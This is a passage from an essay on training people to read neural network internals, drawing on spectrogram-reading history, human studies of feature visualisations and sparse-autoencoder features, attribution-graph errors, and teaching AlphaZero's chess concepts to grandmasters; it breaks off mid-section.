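She needs new experiments to test the new explanation, because she already knows the results of the old ones. She gives a probability of 0.9 that removing C and D together will change the answer, and it does. She gives a probability of 0.2 that removing E while restoring A's normal output will change it, and it doesn't. Her average for this round is 0.025, though two predictions are far too few to show that she has improved. She opens the answer key only after this round, to check whether she predicted well for the right reasons. She could also give her explanation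 to a colleague who hasn't seen the model and score the colleague's predictions.

Removing a single part of a large model usually changes nothing. If only one removal in ten changes the answer, a learner who writes 0.1 every time will score 0.09 without understanding anything. The exercise should therefore include a balanced mix of parts that change the answer when removed and parts that don't, or compare each learner's score with the score from that constant guess.

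The cycle meets Ericsson's first four criteria, and a mentor who picks models to suit the learner's weaknesses would supply the fifth. If a round took ten minutes once she had studied the model, SF's 250 hours would allow 1,500 rounds. She would get a score after every round, whereas a researcher on ordinary projects might wait weeks to learn that she had misread a result.

On a natural model, the learner can do everything except check her explanation against an answer key. She can still score her predictions, but a good score no longer guarantees that her explanation is right. It is unknown how far the skill would carry over. The Berlin student SP did far worse with random digits than with the dates he knew, and someone who had practised only on planted circuits might have similar trouble with a natural model.

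## Spectrogram readers as a precedent for learning to read internals

Speech researchers have already taught people to read a display that once seemed unreadable, and they scored the readers against known answers. The display is the speech spectrogram, a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. The darker a point is, the more energy the voice has at that frequency at that moment. Lori Lamel's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (Lamel, 1988), gives the calculation, which in simplified notation is

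X(t, f) = Σ w(t − m) · x(m) · e^(−2πifm)

Here x is the recorded sound wave, and w is a window that keeps only about 7 milliseconds of it around time t. The sum runs over the moments m in the recording and is large when the sound inside the window vibrates at frequency f. Lamel computed this sum every millisecond for 128 frequencies, so one second of speech became 128,000 numbers, which she drew as shades of grey.

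Like a spectrogram, a transformer's activations are a large grid of numbers. They must contain whatever the model uses to choose its next word, just as a sound wave contains what a listener needs. Anyone can print either grid, but a newcomer can't read it. A spectrogram can also lack evidence that its reader needs. Some weak consonants don't show up in it, so Lamel added extra curves to help readers detect them.

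### Three decades of poor results

Potter, Kopp and Kopp began teaching people to read spectrograms at Bell Laboratories in 1943, hoping that deaf people could learn to follow speech by eye. Trainees learned about four words an hour, all from one speaker. Gabrys (1990) points out in *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms* that this rate stayed constant, so the words they already knew didn't help them learn new ones. At that rate, learning a 20,000-word vocabulary would take 5,000 hours.

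In 1968 the psychologist Alvin Liberman and his colleagues argued that the problem was permanent. Speakers blend neighbouring sounds, so a vowel looks different after a "d" than after a "g". Liberman's group thought that hearing had developed to untangle these sounds but vision had not, and that "no amount of training will cause an appropriate speech decoder to develop" for pictures. Like the pessimistic argument about interpretability, this was a claim about a fixed limit of the human mind.

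Experiments in the early 1970s seemed to support this view. The researchers Klatt and Stevens fully identified only 33% of the sounds in 19 sentences, and 14 readers of Swedish nonsense sentences averaged 38%. But the tests were difficult. Klatt and Stevens viewed each sentence through a moving window 300 milliseconds wide, to stop themselves from guessing words, and the Swedish readers could give only one answer per sound. In an easier test from 1974, two researchers read single consonants between vowels and improved from 75% to 90% with practice.

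### Victor Zue and the people he taught

Victor Zue, a speech researcher at MIT, studied spectrograms for about an hour a day over several years. Lamel, whose thesis Zue supervised, puts his total at 2,000 hours in one place and 2,500 to 3,000 in another. Both estimates are roughly ten times the hours SF spent on digits.

In experiments in 1978 and 1979, Zue used spectrograms to label the sounds in sentences he had never heard. Zue (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, gives his accuracy as 80% to 90%, depending on the conditions and the scoring. In the best-known test, with 499 sounds, Zue could offer up to three labels for each sound and got credit if any of them matched any of three trained phoneticians' labels. He scored 85%, which was also how often the phoneticians agreed with one another. On his first choice alone he scored 67%.

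Rudnicky, Cole and Zue (1978), in *Performance of an expert spectrogram reader. II*, report that the expert did slightly better on nonsense than on English sentences, so he wasn't relying on context to guess the words.

Other people learned with far less practice. The table is based on Lamel's summary of the experiments.

| Reader | Practice | Material | Right on first choice | Right within three choices |
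|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zue | 2,000 to 3,000 hours | 23 sentences | 67% | 85% |
| Five graduate students in Zue's class | 10 hours | 5 sentences | 51% | 83% |
| Stephanie Seneff, a colleague of Lamel's | 30 to 40 hours | 49 sentences | 64% | not given |
| Ten people on a one-week course | 27 hours | 50 words | 40% | not given |

The students' results look close to Zue's, but they read only 104 sounds, and Lamel lists their test as a "group analysis", so the score may reflect what five people could do together. Seneff's record is more informative. She discussed each spectrogram with Zue after reading it, and over the 49 sentences her accuracy rose from 60% to 69% and she became faster.

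Much of this evidence comes from Zue and his collaborators, but some comes from elsewhere. For example, a phonetician in Britain labelled 80% of the sounds in 60 sentences, and a researcher in France got 70% of French consonants right on first choice.

### Learning words and learning sounds

In 1984, Greene, Pisoni and Carrell taught eight people with no background in the subject to recognise 50 whole words from spectrograms of one speaker. After 22 hours, the participants identified 95% of the spectrograms they had trained on, and 76% when new speakers said the same words.

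They also scored 91% on another test with the original speaker. Lamel says it used new recordings of the same words, while Gabrys says it used new words. Only a test with new words would show that people had learned to read the parts. Lamel's is the weaker claim, so it is safer to rely on.

These learners did much better than the ten people on the one-week course, who spent slightly longer and got 40%. But the course taught sounds, from which a reader could in principle work out any word. An interpretability trainee faces a similar choice. She could memorise the labels of 50 features and soon do well on a test of them, or learn to work out what an unfamiliar feature represents and show less progress at first.

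### Five readers and 299 speakers

Lamel's test used 299 speakers, while almost all the early tests used one to five. She cut 615 short pieces from recordings of continuous speech, each containing a consonant such as "p", "t" or "g" with the vowels on either side, so that readers couldn't use the rest of the word. Readers usually had six possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 17%. She recruited five experts, one with over 3,000 hours of experience and four with 300 to 700. All of them had taught a spectrogram course at least three times.

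The readers got 73% to 82% right, depending on the consonant's position in the syllable and what was next to it. Lamel puts them about 10 percentage points below ordinary listeners on average. This slightly understates the gap, because she had deliberately added many pieces that listeners had misheard. On a more representative set, which she considers the fairer comparison, the gap averages about 14 points across her five kinds of consonant, ranging from 3 to 20.

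This is still a good result, since the listeners had practised all their lives. About 70% of the readers' errors matched an error by at least one listener, which suggests that the readers used some of the same information as the listeners. The readers also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. When they gave a single answer, they were right 85% of the time, and when they listed alternatives, their first choice was right 67.5% of the time.

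Lamel suspects that the spectrogram itself caused some of the errors, because it doesn't process sound as the ear does. When she redrew two misread pieces using a model of human hearing, the clues the readers had missed were easier to see. More practice with spectrograms might not have helped much with those pieces.

### How the experts read

Rudnicky and colleagues studied videotapes of Zue at work. He usually began with one pass from left to right, marking a boundary wherever the pattern changed abruptly. Then he labelled the pieces, starting with the easiest regardless of their position. He recognised most of them from their typical appearance and worked out the rest from what he knew about how neighbouring sounds alter one another. *Spectrogram Reading* (University of Illinois, 2018) teaches a similar approach called the "crossword puzzle" method.

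Lamel demonstrates the reasoning on a single recording. The recording opens with a burst of noise, and the voice starts about 90 milliseconds later. A delay that long points to "p", "t" or "k" rather than "b", "d" or "g", and the frequencies in the burst point to "k". A later burst has a delay of about 50 milliseconds, which would suit either "k" or "g". The next sound looks like "w", and since "gw" is rare in English, she keeps "k" as a candidate. She writes the remaining candidates for each sound in columns. "Consequence" is the only word in a 20,000-word dictionary that fits them.

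She never needs to keep the whole spectrogram in mind. She makes each decision from a few clues in one sound and its neighbours, and keeps the undecided alternatives on paper. She is segmenting both the speech, in the phonetician's sense, and the task, in Halford's.

Zue and Lamel also tried to write down the rules. Under one rule, the consonant is "b", "d" or "g" if the voice starts soon after the burst and the next vowel isn't the weak one at the start of "about". Under another, it is one of these three if the voice is visible during the silence before the burst, although the absence of voice there proves nothing. A program using such rules identified 84% of 100 new consonants, compared with 92% for three experts, but a person had checked the program's measurements by hand.

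When Lamel built a larger program, she found the work much harder than she had expected. She concluded that readers do far more than they can explain, even when asked. For example, they can ignore a misleading clue without being able to say in general when to ignore one. So the experts could pass on a good part of their skill in words, but not all of it. Expert graph readers may also have trouble putting all of their skill into words.

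### Why the right clues are hard to find

Gabrys tested one explanation for the difficulty, which is that learners visually divide a spectrogram in the wrong places. A vowel and the consonant after it look like two separate objects, so a learner trying to identify the consonant studies the consonant, even when the clue is in the vowel.

Ten students spent up to four hours learning to read artificial spectrograms with three pairs of consonants. Nine learned to tell "b" from "p", which differed in several visible ways. Six learned to tell "t" from "k", which differed in only one. Only two learned to tell "d" from "g", because the consonants themselves looked identical and differed only in how they bent the dark bands in the neighbouring vowel. Eight of the ten had noticed something odd about those bands, so failing to see the clue can't explain most of the failures.

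A second experiment, with 48 students, complicated the explanation. These students didn't have to name the vowels, and they learned from the bent bands about as easily whether the bands were in the consonant's half of the picture or the other half. A less noticeable clue took longer to learn when it was in the other half, about 16 blocks of practice instead of 10. Gabrys suspects that students in the first experiment had used the bent bands to tell the vowels apart and so never tried them on the consonants, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

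A newcomer can misread features in much the same way. For example, the "capital" feature looks like a detector for "is". Once a teacher tells her to check the next word too, she can do so every time. Gabrys gives an example from the poultry industry, where people reportedly took years to learn to sex day-old chicks by trial and error. Biederman and Shiffrar reduced the task to a simple rule about where to look and what shape to look for.

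Some displays remain difficult even with teaching, though. *An integrated approach for teaching speech spectrogram analysis to engineering students* (2022) reports that students without a background in phonetics still often find spectrograms difficult.

### How far the comparison holds

English has roughly 40 basic sounds, which all speakers share, though each speaker's look a little different. The tool that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. At Potter's rate of four words an hour, learning that many labels would take 7.5 million hours. Such a tool also learns its features from one model's activations, so a new model needs a new list. Nobody could learn every feature the way Zue learned every sound. A person might instead learn a much smaller set of types, such as features that detect something in the input and features that push the model towards a particular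 word, along with the habits of checking that distinguish one type from another.

The other large difference is that people learning to read spectrograms can easily check their answers. *A computer-based course in spectrogram reading* (Carmell, Hosom and Cole, 1999) describes a course with about 5,000 labelled recordings, arranged so that the easiest sounds come first. A student can call up a random word, read it without listening, and then play it. Speech labels aren't perfect, since Zue's phoneticians disagreed about some sounds, and Lamel found a "d" that all 29 listeners and the reader took for a "t". But the speaker meant to say something, and a reading can be checked against that. Because a model's features have no intended meaning, trainees need models with planted circuits or experiments that test their predictions.

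Spectrogram readers also began with knowledge that interpretability researchers mostly lack. They spoke the language, so they knew that "gw" was unlikely. They could also use a physical theory of the mouth and throat to predict, for instance, that closing the lips lowers certain frequencies. Interpretability researchers know a transformer's architecture just as exactly, but they can predict much less from it about which patterns training will produce.

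Finally, reading a spectrogram means recognising what somebody said. The closest task in interpretability is labelling features, and explaining how they interact to produce an answer is a further step. Zue's success is therefore good evidence that training can overcome a knowledge limit, even when each part of a display changes how its neighbours look. It is little evidence about whether training would help people understand mechanisms in which many parts interact at once.

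Spectrogram reading also shows that a few decades of failure can be weak evidence that a skill can't be learned. Liberman's group based its prediction on a plausible theory and twenty years of disappointing results, but Zue refuted it within about a decade through practice. People have been reading attribution graphs for a much shorter time. Zue may have been unusually talented or persistent, and Lamel's other readers were not a random sample, so most people might not reach their level. But after ten to forty hours of teaching, several people could do a useful part of what had taken Zue years to work out.

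Greene's experiment would be easy to adapt. Newcomers could spend 20 hours learning to label features in one model, using features whose effects researchers had already tested, and then try to label unfamiliar features from the same model and from a different one. Greene's readers scored about 15 points lower when the speaker changed than they did on further tests with the original speaker. If scores drop much more than that when the model changes, trainees will have to relearn a large part of the skill with every new release.

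## What people can predict from explanations and pictures of a network

A spectrogram reader has the whole recording on paper, so she can keep her working memory free for the sound she is studying. Some of her success therefore comes from the display rather than her training. Attribution graphs and pictures of a network's units are displays too, so when people predict poorly from them, the cause may be their lack of skill, the layout, or information missing from the display.

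### What a display does for its reader

Ameisen and colleagues published their attribution graphs as interactive web pages. The words of the prompt run along the bottom, the model's layers are stacked above them, and each feature is a point above the word on which it is active. A reader who turns from the Texas features to the "capital" features doesn't have to remember the Texas features, because they stay on the page. The row of blocks in Halford's ordering task helped the children in much the same way.

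The layout also reduces how much she has to search. To see what the model did with the word "Dallas", she reads one column instead of a list of several hundred features. If she clicks on a feature, she sees passages of text on which it is active and a list of the features that influenced it, strongest first, so she doesn't need hundreds of comparisons to find the strongest influence.

Grouping features into a box, such as the one marked "Texas", takes up less space on the screen, but it reduces the load on working memory only if the reader knows what the box contains. The researcher who spent an hour sorting the features does know, but a colleague who opens the finished diagram sees only the label and has to trust it or look inside.

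When features interact, drawing them side by side makes them easy to find, but she still has to work out what they do together.

### New names cost time

Two experiments tested whether naming a group of conditions makes an explanation easier to use. In the earlier one, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), online participants read rules that a computer had supposedly learned about what an alien likes to eat. They also read facts about the alien and a suggested meal, then judged whether the meal fitted the rules. One rule defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". If the alien was coughing at the weekend, it counted as windy, and a later rule gave the right foods for a windy weekend. A medical version applied the same logic to symptoms and drugs.

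The researchers called a defined concept such as "windy" a cognitive chunk. They varied the number of these concepts from one to five, and whether the rules used a concept's name or repeated its definition, such as "checking the news or coughing", each time. They expected names to save time.

Naming concepts in the rules slowed people down. Of the 200 people recruited for this part of the study, 150 passed the practice questions. Each extra concept added 8.4 seconds to their answers in the food version and 4.6 seconds in the medical version. When the rules left the concepts unnamed, they answered 15 seconds faster in the food version and 12 seconds faster in the medical one.

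*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern with a wider range of questions. Participants had to choose a meal, check a given meal, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the response time, and leaving the concepts unnamed shortened it by 8 seconds in the food version and 13 in the medical one. Neither change had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions mostly led to slower answers rather than wrong ones.

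This is weak evidence against chunking, because the participants hadn't learned the concepts well enough to use them as chunks. They had read the definition of "windy" only a few seconds earlier, whereas a chess master has seen thousands of castled kings. The name also gave no hint that the definition involved coughing. Each question concerned a different alien, so participants couldn't get used to one set of definitions. They had to notice the name in a rule, find its definition, check it against the facts, and remember their place in the rule. Smith's volunteers had a similar problem when they were still translating one group of binary digits as the next arrived. In the 2019 experiment, each name also appeared only twice, so it saved little reading.

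A simpler explanation is that every definition adds a line to read. In a separate part of the 2018 study, each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds. The versions with names had three extra lines on average, which would account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 seconds. But in 2019 an extra line added only about one second, so three lines would account for only about three of the 8 to 13 seconds. The comparison is rough because people could skip irrelevant lines in the tests of length but had to use every definition in the tests of concepts. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the delay.

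If the names slowed people down because they were unfamiliar, people should lose less time with practice and eventually save time. Neither study kept the same definitions long enough to test this. A consistent set of labels is probably worth learning for a team that will read hundreds of graphs, but someone who reads a single graph may do better with fewer labels and more of the original features in view.

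The 2019 study also found that people were usually slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they only had to choose a suitable meal. Interpretability researchers constantly ask about such effects.

### Matching photographs to units

The alien's rules were invented, but other experiments have tested whether people can predict what happens inside a real network. Researchers who study image networks often make a picture to show what a unit responds to. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make the unit more active. The result, called a feature visualisation, might be a swirl of fur, eyes or stripes. For years, nobody had measured whether these pictures help people predict what a unit will do.

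Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran a simulation test on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They counted all the neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image as one unit. A participant saw nine pictures that made a unit very active, nine that made it very inactive, and two new photographs, one from each extreme. She had to choose which photograph made the unit more active, and after each choice she learned whether she was right.

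Ten people who knew such networks did this for 45 units. With synthetic pictures they were right 82% of the time, and with no pictures they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and they were 3.7 seconds faster and more confident than with synthetic pictures.

A second experiment with 23 people and 80 units varied the number of pictures. The same people scored 73% with a single photograph that strongly activated the unit and 91% with nine such photographs and nine of the opposite kind, so the better display raised their score by 18 percentage points.

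The researchers deliberately made the task easy by choosing test photographs from the two ends of the unit's range, while most photographs lie somewhere between. A person could also succeed by matching colours or textures without being able to say what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and couldn't tell how participants had made them. These participants met the prediction part of our definition of understanding, but perhaps not the part about explaining a unit to a colleague.

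### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test, in which participants predicted the effect of an intervention. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the unit's activity as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should reduce its activity more than covering the tail.

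The 323 online participants did about equally well with every kind of picture, although synthetic pictures should have had an advantage. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so they can't show whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. A synthetic picture made for the unit might show eyes alone.

| Task | No pictures | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
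|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, with 18 pictures as a guide (2020, first experiment) | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with different people and units (2020, second experiment) | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Choose between two photographs, with one picture as a guide (2020, second experiment) | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies of one photograph (2021) | 60% | about 67% | about 67% |

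People scored 60% without any pictures because common sense helps a little. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would have scored 63%. With the pictures, people scored about seven percentage points higher than without them, but only about four points higher than that simple rule. Scores varied widely between units and were higher when the two patches had very different effects.

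Recognising what activates a unit is therefore much easier than predicting how a change will affect it. Someone who took only the 2020 test could easily have believed they understood GoogLeNet's units well.

People didn't do better at the recognition task with larger networks either. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine image models. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) and 89 million, and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. With photographs, people scored about 80% on every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Scores fell sharply when the test photographs were less extreme.

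The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't tell us much about today's language models. But it doesn't support the hope that single units become easier to understand as networks grow. It also covers only the network's original units, which sparse autoencoders are designed to replace with something clearer.

### Did expertise make no difference?

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues compared 10 people who knew image networks with 13 who didn't, and found no significant difference (p = .44). If the two groups were really equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 44% of the time. The researchers had expected the experts to do better. They concluded that people don't need extensive experience with these networks to do well at this task, and that future studies could use lay participants.

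That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that training is useless, because the task was new and the experts couldn't have practised it. They knew how image networks work, and most had heard of feature visualisations or used them, but they hadn't spent hundreds of hours predicting which photographs activate a unit and checking their answers, the way Victor Zue practised reading spectrograms.

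The lay participants also had relevant practice, because the task mostly requires seeing what several pictures have in common, which everyone with normal sight has done since childhood. Both groups received feedback on every choice, and lay participants in particular said that it helped them learn new strategies, so they may have caught up during the experiment.

The groups were also small. If people's average scores typically differ by about five percentage points for reasons unrelated to expertise, a comparison of 10 people with 13 would miss a real three-point advantage about three times in four.

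High scores don't fully explain why experts didn't stand out. On the test with 18 photographs, the average was 91%, too close to 100% for experts to stand out. But the same people also worked with synthetic pictures, where there was plenty of room for improvement, and the gap between experts and others was no clearer.

The test with covered patches left even more room for improvement, but it didn't test trained readers. Its two "experts" were the study's first authors, who had designed the task. They scored between 1 and 6 points higher than the online participants, depending on the kind of picture. Nobody received feedback during the main part of the test, and each online participant answered only 18 scored questions.

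A fair test would train people on the covered-patch task itself. Participants took between 4 and 9 seconds per answer. At 10 seconds each, including feedback, 20 hours of practice would allow 7,200 attempts, 400 times as many as each online participant made. To show that training helps, the trained group would have to beat newcomers on units neither group had seen. Until somebody does this, the image studies show only that general knowledge of networks gives no large advantage on an unfamiliar perceptual task.

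### Two hours with a tool, and 25 minutes for two features

Researchers have since begun to study how people use the features that sparse autoencoders find. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort text into categories. In the paper's example, the model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, including one that is active on sports statistics. For each feature, the tool shows passages that activate it and how the model classified the articles containing them. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature.

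Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and some practice, they had 30 minutes to explore the news model. That was only 0.3 seconds per feature, but they could rank the features, for instance by how often the model made mistakes on articles that activated them. In interviews, they said the rankings were helpful.

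They also described problems that more skill would not solve. The tool displayed only a few words around the point where a feature was most active, although words further away could affect it. When users copied a passage into the test box, the feature sometimes responded differently. Without the full article, they couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified it or the dataset's label was wrong. Most wanted to see all the features active on one piece of text, but the tool focused on one feature at a time. Some doubted the quality of the features themselves.

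These are useful comments on a display, but the study didn't score the students' predictions, so it can't show how well they understood the model. Two hours is also too short to measure the effect of practice.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) scored people's predictions of how active two features of an image model were on photographs of birds. For each feature, participants saw five photographs divided into 16 squares, with a number from 0 to 2 in each square showing how active the feature was there. They described what the feature responded to, then predicted the numbers for ten new photographs.

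Most people worked out that one feature responded to branches and the other to water. Predicting the numbers was harder. On a scale where 1 means that predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values and 0 means no relation, people averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Participants differed a lot, especially on water. The researchers excluded 5 of the 21 participants for vague or missing descriptions, so the averages may be too high. A language model given written captions of the squares scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, but two features are too few for a general comparison.

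A correct label therefore didn't guarantee good predictions. A reader can't tell from the label "water" whether the feature is more active on ripples than on a smooth surface, or how to score a square that is half water. One participant saw a clear difference between squares marked 0 and 1 but couldn't explain the difference between 1 and 2. Practice with feedback might teach people such details, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

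The work was also slow. People took 25 minutes on average to go through the two features. The researchers used only two to avoid overloading participants, but the autoencoder had 12,288. Even if every feature were as simple as "water", one person working at the same speed would need 2,560 hours to go through them all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

### When a perfect reader would still be wrong

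A reader can also follow a graph correctly and still make a wrong prediction because the graph is wrong. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens with one common kind of autoencoder. This kind scores every feature, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones (16 of 32,768 in one of Li's examples), and sets the rest to zero.

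An attribution graph predicts how the scores will change if a researcher suppresses a feature in an earlier layer. But it assumes that the same features will be kept after the change, which can be wrong. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only the two features with the highest scores, and suppressing an earlier feature slightly lowers the score of feature B.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | True change in strength | Change predicted by the graph |
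|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5.7 | −6 | −0.3 |
| C | 5.9 | 5.9 | +5.9 | 0 |

B falls just below C, so C replaces it. B's strength drops from 6 to zero, and C's jumps from zero to 5.9. The graph correctly predicts the small change in B's score but misses the swap. Li measures the mistake as

error = ‖predicted change − true change‖ / ‖true change‖

where the bars mean that we square the numbers in the list, add them up and take the square root. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change at all has an error of 1. In this example the error is 8.20 / 8.41, or about 0.97, so the graph is barely better than no prediction.

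In five pairs of published autoencoders for small language models, suppressing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, the graph's typical error was 0.739, but it fell to 0.121 when Li added the predicted changes to all the scores and selected the highest again.

However, selecting again made predictions worse when Li tested the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. The original graph's average error was 0.146, compared with 0.285 after selecting again, both in the units the model uses to score possible next words. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's description of the activations jumps, although the activations themselves may hardly move. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to describe shifts the other way and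 cancels much of the jump. Many of the swaps are therefore partly a product of the autoencoder, and a researcher who wants to predict the model's answer may do better to ignore them.

The size of the problem also depends on the tool. An autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score had an error of only 0.075 without selecting features again, because a feature that crosses zero enters or leaves gradually. The transcoder behind Anthropic's graphs uses a threshold for each feature, which Li didn't test, and the models in the study had at most 160 million parameters. The exact figures may therefore not apply to graphs of Claude.

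Still, the result distinguishes errors caused by missing evidence from errors caused by the reader. A reader who follows every line in the original graph and does all the arithmetic correctly will have a typical error of 0.739 when she predicts which features will change. More practice at reading the graph won't help, because the features just below the cutoff don't appear in it. Selecting the features again would cut her error to 0.121 without any change in her skill. She could also suppress the feature and run the model again, which gives the exact answer and was faster than Li's improved method in most of the timings.

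Researchers who test people's predictions can also score a program that predicts directly from the graph, which lets them measure the graph's limits separately from the reader's. Suppose the program predicts 80 of 100 interventions correctly, while a trainee gets 55 right before practice and 75 afterwards. Training has closed 20 points of the 25-point gap, and she would need information that isn't in the graph to score above 80.

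The 67% score on covered photographs can't be divided in this way. People may have failed to use information in the pictures, or perhaps nobody could have done much better with them. The study's only estimate of the best possible human score came from its two first authors. In the alien experiments, the rules were complete and correct, so a perfect reader would have made no mistakes and better evidence could not have helped. People still did worse when they had to predict the effect of a change.

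## Grandmasters learning concepts taken from AlphaZero

Branches, water and dogs' eyes have ordinary names, so a person trying to label a feature for one of them already has the concept she needs. A network that does something better than any human may also use concepts that people lack. People would need to be taught these concepts before any display could make them readable.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for new concepts inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four of the world's best players.

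### Concepts that only a machine has

Schut and colleagues distinguish between concepts that people and machines share, those that only people have, and those that only machines have. As an example of machine-only knowledge, they cite the 37th move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that a general idea probably lay behind the move, and that people have yet to understand it.

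Researchers usually look for concepts that people and AI models share, because they have to know what they are looking for. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. But familiar concepts may not account for all of a strong player's skill. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that the test couldn't read.

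Schut and colleagues looked for signs of new concepts by running AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counting how many independent directions they needed to describe the activations. In layer 19, they needed 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. For the positions themselves, the counts were nearly equal (728 and 730). This is only a rough sign of new concepts, since an extra direction may not be anything a chess player would call an idea.

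### Finding a direction in the activations

The researchers first looked for positions where a concept AlphaZero had learned late in training was likely to matter. They took two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker, and kept positions where the two chose different moves.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out lines of play. It settles on one line and rejects the others. If it chose the line because of some plan, a pattern in the activations should be stronger along that line than along the rejected ones. Schut and colleagues look for the pattern by solving

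minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

Here v is the direction they want to find, a list with one number for each neuron in a layer. The activations t moves into the chosen line are z⁺ₜ, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ are the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the line, and T̃ is the latest branching point they consider, usually five moves before the end. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the entries of v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, so only a few neurons affect the score.

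Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations of 2, 1 and 5 on the chosen line and 2, 3 and 1 on a rejected one. The first neuron's activation is the same on both lines, the second's is lower by 2 on the chosen line, and the third's is higher by 4. Suppose also that the chosen line must score at least 1 point more than the rejected one, since without some margin, setting v to all zeros would satisfy the formula. The smallest solution gives the third neuron a weight of 0.25 and the others zero. Layer 19 has 16,384 neurons, so a single comparison would leave many possible directions. Comparing the chosen line with several rejected ones, at several depths, rules out many of them.

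When AlphaZero chooses a line to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the resulting directions stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each one, they collected more positions in which the same v separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others.

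For comparison, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again paired with AlphaZero's preferred moves. Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more, both on new examples of it and on random positions.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then tested the rest for novelty by trying to rebuild each v from directions found in human games, and then from directions found in AlphaZero's games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions the researchers used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 survived both stages.

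A concept that passes the test fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may still know it, because grandmasters could understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles. Each puzzle is a position in which the concept applies, and the solution is AlphaZero's move.

In one of them, the grandmaster who tried the puzzle moved White's bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop where Black will want to attack it with a pawn, then retreats it to that square. This draws Black's pawn forward and leaves Black's king more exposed. White can soon give up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be losing.

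Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and about giving up material for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues think the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines such ideas. They admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept, and that their description may be incomplete.

### Four grandmasters and 11 more puzzles

All four players had won a world championship, in classical, blitz or women's chess. The test had three phases:

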